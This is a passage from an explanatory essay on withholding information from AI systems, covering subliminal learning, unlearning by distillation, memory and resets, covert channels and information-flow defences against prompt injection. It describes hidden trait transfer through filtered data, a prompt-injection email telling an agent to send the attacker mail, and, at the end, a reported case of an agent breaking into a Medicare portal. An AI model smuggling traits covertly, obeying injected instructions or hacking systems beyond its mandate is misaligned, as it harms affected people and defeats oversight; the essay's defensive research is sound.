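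Finally, developers use modern models to help with training. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models (2026)* describes using GPT-5 nano to screen fine-tuning examples and reject facts that could become outdated. This screen doesn't test whether anybody could have known a fact at the time of the model's cutoff. For example, the instructions accept the statement that version 18 of the programming tool React introduced a certain feature, because it will always be true. But React 18 came out in 2022, so the statement would be a leak in any model with an earlier cutoff.

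Levine and colleagues used modern models more heavily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers during training, and its average rating for instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. They then trained talkie on its own conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways. After training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles.

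A judge can pass on information without stating any facts. Each choice between two answers can carry up to one bit about the judge's preferences, and training may use many thousands of choices. A teacher passes on much more, because the student learns from whole texts. Since 2025, researchers have found that information about a withheld subject can reach the student even after every sentence mentioning that subject is deleted from those texts.

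### A preference for cats, in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from generated data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student model on the remaining lists (10,000 in Nief and colleagues' version) without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

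The data processing inequality still holds here. The lists came from a model that had been told to love cats, and that instruction slightly changed which numbers it produced. The lists therefore still carried information about the preference after the filter had removed every word about cats.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that the teacher and student started from the same weights. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change $\delta$, which came from one step of training to prefer cats. On a given list of numbers, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change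 by

$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Since the teacher's step strengthened its preference for cats, the student's step will tend to strengthen the student's preference too, or at least not weaken it. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and this guarantee no longer holds. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

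### How far the effect extends

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a fixed model, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. Before training on one teacher's numbers, a Qwen model chose wolves in about 9% of its answers. After training, it chose them in about 50% if it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% if it had none.

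Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, and also found it between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs. Between identical Pythia models, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, and among these the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, this happened for 19% of students, with a median increase of 0.8 points, though in one case the increase reached 61 points.

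So shared starting weights aren't necessary, and how much they help depends on the models and the method. They strengthened the effect in Pythia models. In another family, OLMo, the effect was no stronger between models that shared only their starting weights than between models that shared neither starting weights nor training text. In both families, the effect was strongest between identical models when the student learned from lists of numbers, but identical models had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

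Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student got worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues had to retrain two models for the comparison because some public models that were supposed to have different starting weights actually had the same ones. This shows that developers can be mistaken about what went into a model even when they publish everything about it.

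The signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched the originals only in how often they began with each number. In Pythia models, these lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference, though no single list would look suspicious to a reviewer.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the kind of information a developer would want to withhold, which is not much like a fondness for wolves. The researchers created a small neural network with random weights that turned four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model to predict its outputs from 50,000 examples. Nobody could work out those outputs by reasoning, and no text on the web contained them. The teacher then answered general questions and continued lists of words, and the researchers removed every response that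 contained digits or terms from the task.

A student trained on this material learned part of an arbitrary function from text about other things. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple straight-line formula fitted to the true data. Before training, the student almost never produced an answer in the right format.

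This result needed favourable conditions. The student began as a copy of the same model as the teacher, and it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point. When it trained on only the words the teacher chose, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function. Training on ordinary text did strengthen an ability the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.

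The effect doesn't require a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers, in lists of truly random ones, it should not learn to predict. The result is preliminary, but it means that a filter can itself pass information to the model, because the choice of what to leave out depends on what the person or program making it knows.

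None of these experiments showed a teacher passing on a fact such as a minister's name. If the bridge company used a general-purpose teacher and removed every political word from its examples, the model trained on them probably wouldn't learn most of the teacher's political knowledge. But the company couldn't confirm this by reading the examples.

### Distilling after unlearning

Distillation can also be used to remove knowledge deliberately. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs matched almost perfectly. However, with a little retraining on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English model could learn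 it. The imitation had changed its behaviour, but its weights still held much of what it had learned about Korean.

A student with fresh random weights did much better. It imitated the English model equally well, and afterwards it learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

In practice, a developer won't have a teacher model that entirely lacks the unwanted skill. Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model, then trained new student models to imitate the results. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and some came close to the resistance of a model trained on filtered data. The same approach worked for arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the unlearning method left more of the unwanted skill visible in the teacher's answers.

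Starting from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. The student then learns to imitate the unlearned model. More damage gave more protection but required more training. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

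These findings are mostly consistent with subliminal learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the Korean survived in the old weights, while a student with fresh weights got mainly what the teacher's outputs expressed. Lists of numbers also usually passed on very little between different models. The remaining tension may come from differences in what was measured. Lee and colleagues measured how fast a model relearned a whole language or a kind of arithmetic, while Tang and colleagues looked for small shifts in a single preference. A student could pass the relearning test and still have picked up a slight bias from its teacher.

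### What Drexler's distillation would need

Drexler's distilled learner is supposed to keep the ability to learn and lose almost everything else. Lee and colleagues give this idea some support by showing that a new model can take on an old one's useful behaviour without its hidden knowledge. Their work also shows why Drexler was right to require more than good behaviour, since a learner could pass every test of ignorance and still recover its old knowledge after a few steps of training, as the bilingual model did with Korean. His requirement that the learner also be as small as possible might prevent this, because stored knowledge takes up space.

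Compression might remove subliminal traits for the same reason. But a slight preference may take up very few bits, and none of these experiments rewarded the student for being small, so nobody knows how well this would work.

The results are a bigger problem for the record of teaching material that Drexler wanted auditors to check. That record accounts for everything a learner knows only if it also covers how people or machines produced the material. For a list of numbers written by a model, an auditor would need to know which teacher model wrote it, what the teacher had received, and whether the teacher and student started from the same weights. The auditor would need to know the same things about any model that had trained the teacher.

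Training from fresh weights therefore makes the restriction much more effective. If the bridge company instead fine-tuned a general-purpose model on examples written by another copy of that model, the political knowledge from pretraining would still be in the weights. The teacher and student would also be the same model, the pairing in which lists of numbers passed on preferences most strongly.

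## What digital hardware allows: resets, memory and unintended physical inputs

Careful training limits the information a model has when it is released. Whether that limit lasts depends on Drexler's fourth premise, that digital memory lets developers separate task performance from cumulative learning.

A digital model stores what it has learned in a file. Developers can copy the file exactly, load it onto a thousand machines, log every token that each copy receives, and erase a copy's working memory when it finishes. When an engineer reads a newspaper, by contrast, the connections between her neurons change, and nobody can restore them to their earlier state.

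They can also run one copy twice on the same input, but getting the same output takes more care. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so both runs need the same random numbers. Both runs also need to add numbers in the same order, because computers round. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A busy server may group users' requests differently and change the order of the sums, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

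### A restart, step by step

Suppose the bridge company runs its assistant under checkpoint/restart, with fixed ("frozen") weights.

1. Developers store the finished weights, the tokenizer and the standing instructions. They also compute a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to these files.
2. On Monday an engineer submits a task. The server loads the weights and builds a context from the standing instructions and the engineer's text, which mentions the mayor and the vote in May.
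3. The model produces its design one token at a time. The server adds each token to the context and keeps intermediate results in working memory, but it never changes the weights.
4. The server sends the design to the engineer and saves a log where the model cannot read it.
5. The server erases the context and the intermediate results. Tuesday's task starts again from the stored files.

Let $\theta$ be the weights, $c$ the standing instructions, $x_t$ the input for task $t$ and $r_t$ the random numbers. The output is then

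$$y_t=f(\theta,\,c,\,x_t,\,r_t).$$

The right-hand side includes nothing from earlier tasks, so Tuesday's design can reflect the vote only if the weights, the instructions or Tuesday's own input contain information about it. Drexler pointed out in 2015 that a fixed starting state also makes a system behave consistently and helps engineers find faults, so companies have reasons unrelated to safety to use one.

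But the server erases only its own memory. If the engineer pastes Monday's design into Tuesday's task, the model receives the deadline too. A restart also doesn't limit the information the model collects within a single task. An agent that works on one bridge for three days may receive more information than a chatbot does in hundreds of short conversations, and a company could technically satisfy the rule by calling a year's work one task.

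### Belrose and Pope's case for control

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope built a much broader argument on these properties of digital systems, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In passages that Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that developers fully control what an AI system senses and can read and adjust its weights, which nobody can do with the connections in a human brain, or even a mouse's. They also argue that developers can run many experiments and reset the system's memory each time, so that it cannot adapt to them. A psychologist's subject would remember earlier versions of a question asked in fifty wordings, but a model can be given each wording with no memory of the others.

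*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the weights is far from understanding what goes on in them, and that research into understanding them is slow. This is a good reply to the broader argument, since developers can't do much with weights they don't understand. But it hardly weakens the point about restarts, because developers don't need to understand a context to erase it.

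Byrnes expects future AI to learn more as brains do, by changing its own weights while it works. He objects that once such a system had read the morning newspaper, it would no longer be the system developers had tested, so their results would be open to question. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Belrose answers that developers could include this kind of learning in their experiments and roll the system back to an earlier state. Kaj Sotala adds that if somebody had studied him for a year with access to his thoughts, his reading one newspaper wouldn't make all their predictions about him worthless.

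Byrnes agrees that one newspaper would probably do no harm, but he thinks the right comparison is with how a person changes over years. He imagines a world where companies could clone any adult. He thinks they would often prefer a capable generalist who could learn on the job to a ready-made chemist or widget designer from a catalogue, because real jobs combine too many specialities for any catalogue to cover. His example is a job that involves rural Florida's zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness.

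This objection also applies to Drexler's plan for narrow specialists, which roughly matches the catalogue. Belrose is right that developers could roll a system back every evening. But if Byrnes is right about what customers want, each rollback would discard something they had paid for, and the safety argument depends on developers rolling the system back anyway.

Sam Marks, another commenter, accepts that control over inputs is a real advantage that developers have with AI but not with people. He worries most about systems that are much smarter than any human and that developers align in a laboratory, then release into the world. Many of these systems' interactions after release, including those with other AI systems, would be hard to monitor. Developers have the most control over inputs during laboratory tests, but they need it more after release.

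Byrnes also doubts that controlling sensory input achieves much, because a person can lie in bed, stare into space and work out something new in string theory. This doesn't undermine the premise about absent information, since thinking alone won't reveal who the transport minister is. But it means a log of inputs won't show everything a system has worked out from them. A frozen model loses such conclusions at the next restart, unless it can write them down.

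### Notes that outlast the restart

Many current products let the model write things down. If $m_t$ is whatever the product has stored after task $t$, the equation becomes

$$y_t=f(\theta,\,c,\,x_t,\,m_{t-1},\,r_t),\qquad m_t=g(m_{t-1},\,x_t,\,y_t).$$

Each memory depends on the one before it, so an output can now depend on every task since the memory was last empty.

Memory is now a standard feature of chat assistants. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved facts to all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying customers. All Claude users now have a memory feature too. Users can turn memory off, and its wide availability doesn't establish how many conversations draw on it. Stored memory can also be hard to audit. For example, a note that the engineer "prefers designs that finish by spring" doesn't mention politics, even though the preference came from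 the mayor's deadline.

Agents leave notes because a long job may not fit into one context. Some of these notes are easy to find, such as the files that Anthropic's memory tool keeps. Others are scattered through the work. An agent might write "must finish before the May vote" in a comment inside a program, or in the description of a change to a drawing. Even if the next run starts with an empty context, it gets the information back when it reads that note. For a complete restart, the company would have to restore the agent's working folders as well as the model.

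Retraining on logs has the most lasting effect, because it moves information from old conversations into the weights. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train new models on the chats and coding sessions of consumer users who didn't opt out. The change did not cover business customers, so conversations on the bridge company's official account would have been excluded. But if an engineer had discussed the mayor on a personal account, that conversation might have been used to train the next model.

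Drexler expected developers to learn from use in this way. His 2019 report describes how they can pool the experience of many deployed systems, such as self-driving vehicles, and learn from it centrally. Pooling is compatible with the fourth premise because the learning happens in a separate step that developers can inspect or skip. But the fixed starting state then lasts only until the next version, and the logs become training data that somebody has to filter. The company would do better to retrain each time from a version that had never learned from logs than to keep fine-tuning the latest one. That way, a document that slipped through the filter once would not stay in the weights permanently.

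Premise 4 is therefore true of what digital hardware permits, but it poorly describes many products built on that hardware, because developers give them memory to make them more useful.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

Engineers can reset only the state they know about and log only the inputs they know about. A computer's ones and zeros are an abstraction over voltages that vary continuously. Heat, radio waves and neighbouring components all affect these voltages. Drexler writes that limits on information hold whether the hardware is digital, analogue or quantum. That is right in principle, but a device's inputs are much harder to list when they include the temperature of the room.

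Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, gives the best-known example. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Instead of designing it, he let a program evolve it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can change. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone. Its score was

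$$\text{fitness}\ \propto\ \Big|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t\;-\;k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\Big| ,$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. The program kept the best candidate and bred the rest of the next generation from the higher scorers, with random mutations.

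The score rewarded only a difference in voltage. The circuit had no clock, and its cells reacted roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit performed the task without visible error, though many people had thought it impossible.

Thompson then froze the output of one cell after another to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Freezing one of them still badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it made mistakes when a 60-watt bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or when opening the laboratory windows cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip,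 it lost about 7% of its score.

A later experiment produced circuits that used an input nobody had provided. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. Transistors seldom start to oscillate by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. These signals were steady enough to pass the two-millisecond test. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

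Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench. Reloading the same design restarted the oscillation, whether the iron was on or off. This worked only if the program set the switches in the original order, perhaps because that order left a particular electric charge behind. The design did not describe the circuit's whole state, so reloading it did not always reset the circuit completely.

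### What clocked logic blocks

In both experiments, the search adjusted physical connections and scored measured voltages, so anything that changed the voltage could improve the score. Training a language model adjusts numbers, and the score usually depends only on numbers the computer calculates from them. Ordinary digital hardware does much to shield those calculations from their surroundings.

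Each logic gate pushes its output towards a high or a low voltage, so a small disturbance usually dies out at the next gate. A clock makes the circuit wait for its signals to settle before it stores a result, so it makes no difference whether a signal took two nanoseconds or three. Thompson explains that conventional designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can predict what the whole will do. His experiment deliberately dropped those restrictions.

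Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained evolution may exploit any physical property that can influence a circuit. In a working server, a radio in the next room normally doesn't affect the stored numbers, so training has nothing to exploit. A strong enough disturbance can flip a bit, but server memory commonly corrects single errors. Even an uncorrected flip would be noise to the model unless the flips followed a pattern and training rewarded the model for responding to that pattern. An evolved radio is therefore very unlikely in a trained model running on clocked hardware.

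### Covert channels

Programs can also communicate by unintended routes that leave every bit intact. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing information to any program except the one that called it. A customer might run confidential accounts through somebody else's tax software and want to be sure the software's owner learns nothing from them. Lampson divided leaks into three groups. The software could write the data to storage that another program reads. It could use a legitimate channel, such as the bill, and encode the data in the amount charged. Or it could use a *covert channel*, which nobody intended for communication. It might keep the computer busy for one second to signal a 1 and idle for the next to signal a 0, while another program measured how fast its own work ran. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every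 channel in an even moderately complex system.

Lampson was concerned with information getting out of a system. His problem also matters for Drexler's argument, which is about information getting in, because a leak from one system can be an input to another on the same machine. Suppose the company's chat-and-sketch bot has information about the transport minister and runs on the same server as the design generators, which should have none. If the bot leaked one bit per second, the generators could receive enough information in four seconds to identify which of sixteen politicians is the minister.

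For that to happen, the bot would have to control its workload, the design generators would have to measure their own speed, and both would need to use the same code. That would be difficult for systems that exchange only specifications and designs, and the specifications themselves would be an easier way to pass information. The company could remove most of the remaining risk by running each part on its own machine, though this would leave some expensive hardware idle.

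### What a model can find out about its server

A frozen model that receives only tokens has no direct way to tell how much time passed between them. Its rounding errors may depend slightly on how busy the server is, but ordinary training doesn't reward a model for detecting this, and knowing the server's workload would reveal little else.

A model that can run programs doesn't need such a faint signal, because it can ask the operating system for the date, the processor type and the machine's name. An error message may also include a user's name or the path of a folder called "ministry-bridge". A developer who records only the documents and questions sent to the model will overlook these facts. To withhold them, the developer can run the programs in an environment with a fixed date and generic names.

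Training can also give a model information about the hardware when the score depends on a physical measurement. Suppose a developer trains a model to write fast programs by rewarding shorter running times. Running time depends on the processor's cache sizes and on how many calculations it can do at once. Over many thousands of trials, the model's weights could reflect these details even if no document in the training data describes the machine. This is much closer to Thompson's experiment than ordinary training is, because a measurement of a real device determines which changes survive. A developer who wanted to withhold facts about the hardware would have to score the programs another way, such as by counting their operations.

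## Controlling what a deployed system reads

Even if a model's weights contain none of the withheld information and its server is well isolated, the model can still receive that information once it is in use. An engineer may mention the transport minister, a web search may return a newspaper article, or another firm's agent may explain by email why its client wants a different route. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed that filtering the training data doesn't prevent this, and stored memory can bring the material back weeks later. The bridge company therefore has to restrict what its assistant reads as well as its training data.

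### Reading up and noninterference

Security engineers have worked on a similar problem since computers first held files that only some users were allowed to see. In the early 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed access rules for the US Department of Defense. Every document $o$ has a classification $c(o)$, such as unclassified or top secret. Every *subject* $s$, meaning a person or a running program, has a clearance $c(s)$ on the same scale.

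- A subject may read a document only if $c(o)\le c(s)$, a rule known as "no read up".
- A subject may write to a document only if $c(s)\le c(o)$, or "no write down". This stops a cleared program from copying a secret into a file that anyone can open.

At the bridge company, the assistant is the subject with low clearance, and politics is what the company has classified.

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter property, *noninterference*, which is about what the restricted party can observe. Let $\ell$ be the permitted inputs to a computer system, $h$ the secret ones, and $O(\ell,h)$ everything the restricted party observes. The system has the property if

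$$O(\ell,h)=O(\ell,h')\quad\text{for all }\ell,\,h,\,h'.$$

The restricted party observes exactly the same thing whatever the secrets are. If chance is involved, the probability distribution of the party's observations must not depend on the secrets.

Suppose a scheduling program has clearance for politics and a design program doesn't. They save files to the same disk, each in its own folder. If the election is in May, the scheduling program saves enough maps to fill the disk, and the design program gets the message "disk full" when it tries to save a drawing. If the election is in October, the scheduling program saves nothing, and the design program gets the message "saved". The design program never opens a political file, and the maps go into a political folder, so both of Bell and LaPadula's rules hold. Noninterference fails because changing only the secret election date changes what the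 design program observes.

Noninterference is still weaker than Drexler's argument requires, because it compares only cases in which the permitted inputs stay the same. If the company treats the construction deadline as a permitted input, the assistant can still guess from an early May deadline that there is a vote that month, even if the system satisfies noninterference. Formally, noninterference guarantees that $I(H;O\mid L)=0$, so the observations add nothing about the secret to what the permitted inputs already reveal. It places no limit on $I(H;L)$, the information those inputs reveal by themselves.

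A secret in a language model's context can generally affect what the model writes. An application can mark some text as trusted and the rest as untrusted, but *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that the model reads all of it as one sequence. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories. A second model then tried to pick which of two stories came from a model that had been given a particular word. It did worse than chance for all but one of the writing models, because they had avoided the word so thoroughly that an unrelated story seemed closer to it. Anyone who knew this could beat chance by picking the other story.

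*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a more damaging version, in which a model trained as an attacker extracted full Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Similarly, if the bridge company told one component of its assistant not to share political information with the others, that information could still affect what the component passed to them.

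Keeping the text out of the context works much better. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that two runs with the same admitted material, question, policy and random numbers reach the same decision, whatever the excluded material contains. If the system has memory, both runs must also start from the same memory. The paper calls this a sufficient architecture, "not an automatic property of a language model".

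### Labels on data

An agent may read a dozen sources in one task, so a single clearance for the entire program is too crude. *Information-flow tracking* attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y,$$

where the *join* $\sqcup$ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

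Developers mostly use these labels on agents to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send the attacker the top email in the mailbox. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the aim as stopping untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions, even when the text looks harmless.

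It is hard to tell which parts of its context a language model used, so the safe choice is to give its answer a label that combines the restrictions on everything in the context. But the restrictions then build up. Engineers had met this problem by 1969 in a scheme called the high-water mark. If a clerk working on a secret report checked a spelling in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary would become secret. Similarly, an agent that reads one untrusted email can no longer take any action that requires a trusted context.

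### Answering an email with an attachment

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to answer Ana's latest email using the soil figures in her attachment. The last page of the attachment contains an attacker's instruction to send the company's tender prices to an outside address.

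CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For this task, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the engineer's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to fetch the email, extract the figures, put them in a reply and send it to Ana.
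2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the attachment and returns the figures in a fixed format. The interpreter stores them in a variable, and the privileged model never sees them.
4. Before sending the reply, the interpreter checks it against a policy. It might refuse if the recipient's address came from the attachment, or if Ana isn't allowed to read something in the text.

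Even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's instruction, the instruction can only change the value of a variable. Ana might get the wrong soil figures for the bridge, which would be serious, but the tender prices won't leak because no step in the program fetches them.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When its planner fetches the email, it receives a variable name in place of each untrusted field. It has a quarantined model write a reply from those variables, then calls the email tool to send the result to Ana. A policy check allows the call because the planner chose it without seeing any untrusted text.

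Suppose the engineer also wants a meeting booked if Ana asks for one. The planner then needs some information from the email. FIDES lets the planner send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and see the answer, which carries at most one bit. The planner can also open the whole email, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks important actions from that point on.

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too strict, because it would more or less prohibit an agent from writing anything public after using a tool that might have read a secret. FIDES instead enforces *explicit secrecy*, which prevents the direct copying of secrets but lets an observer infer something about them from which tools the agent uses.

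### The cost in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Using GPT-4o, an agent without protection carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES carried out none when it enforced its policies, and 21 when it didn't, because the planner could open untrusted variables and carry on. The protection made the agent much less useful, even when nobody was attacking it:

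| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The table shows the share of tasks completed. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Others occurred because GPT-4o mishandled variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models would probably do better.

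When Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49. CaMeL and their own extension of it each blocked 17 harmless tasks and failed another 22 because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that the extra running time of these methods limits their use where agents have to respond quickly.

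Several designs from 2026 try to keep agents more useful under these restrictions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia gives its planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening text that would block a later step. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

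*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write out in advance what to do in each likely situation, and its plans average about 40 branches. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can still influence which branch runs, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

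*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for agent programs written in its own small language. *PACE* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls, uses noninterference only as a standard for comparison.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that the influence of untrusted data also spreads when a model rewords it, bases a decision on it or saves it in memory for a later session. In 400 test scenarios, the paper's tool detected this spread substantially better than FIDES-style tracking. The tool works offline, so it is better suited to audits than to blocking data flows as they happen.

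### From hostile instructions to withheld subjects

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, but that outside data may not be. Drexler's argument, however, requires protection against ordinary, accurate information, which may well come from a trusted colleague.

The mechanism still suits his purpose quite well, because protecting a planner from untrusted data already means controlling what it reads. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed Bell and LaPadula's rules to protect data from corruption, so that a trusted program could not read less trusted data. FIDES applies a similar idea when it hides any value whose label is more restrictive than the planner's context. Labels can cover things other than trust, so the bridge company could add one for politics. The planner would see a variable name in place of each political passage, and could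 forward the passage to someone without receiving its contents.

Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the company wouldn't have to rely on the planner's cooperation or understand its weights. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks a plan before it runs. An auditor could in principle use this check to confirm that no value from a political source would reach the design tool.

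None of the published results show how well this would work. In the FIDES tests, the software hid only untrusted data, so even a confidential letter from a trusted official would have entered the planner's context. The engineer's own message also counts as trusted, so the planner would see the mayor's wish about the May vote in it. Users can also undo the restriction in Prudentia by vouching for a document, which lets the planner read all of it. That is fine when the aim is to stop attackers, but not when it is to keep the planner from learning about a subject.

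Labelling data by subject is also harder than labelling it by source. Software can easily record that a file came from the ministry's website, but recognising political content in an engineer's report requires a classifier, which will make the same sorts of mistakes as one that filters training data.

Even with perfect labels, the planner could collect information one answer at a time. Four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the minister among sixteen politicians, but FIDES gives a yes-or-no answer the same label however many the planner has collected. A safety argument would need a limit on how much the planner can collect in each task.

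The quarantined model still reads everything. The company could claim at most that its planner lacked the information, and only if the planner's weights did not contain it either. That might be enough if the quarantined model had no tools, kept no memory between runs and could return only soil figures.

### A date limit on searches

Developers can also restrict a search tool by date. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that propose research ideas could anticipate directions that people took after 1 January 2026. During testing, the agents had no internet access and could search only papers from before that date.

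However, the researchers had trained some of the agents by rewarding them partly for matching 14,500 papers published after the search cutoff. The 277 test papers weren't among these, so training hadn't directly rewarded the answers. But the researchers had split the training and test papers at random, so the agents could have learned from the rewards which kinds of ideas became popular in early 2026. Even if the search limit worked perfectly, training had already put information from after the cutoff into those agents' weights.

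A date limit on searches controls only part of the context and has no effect on the weights. If the bridge company restricted its search tool to pages from before 1950, a general-purpose model could still name a recent minister. The weights of talkie contain very little from after 1930, but one unrestricted search could add the winner of the last election to its context.

### The Medicare portal breach

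An agent that can act on the web may also get past restrictions that somebody else maintains. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

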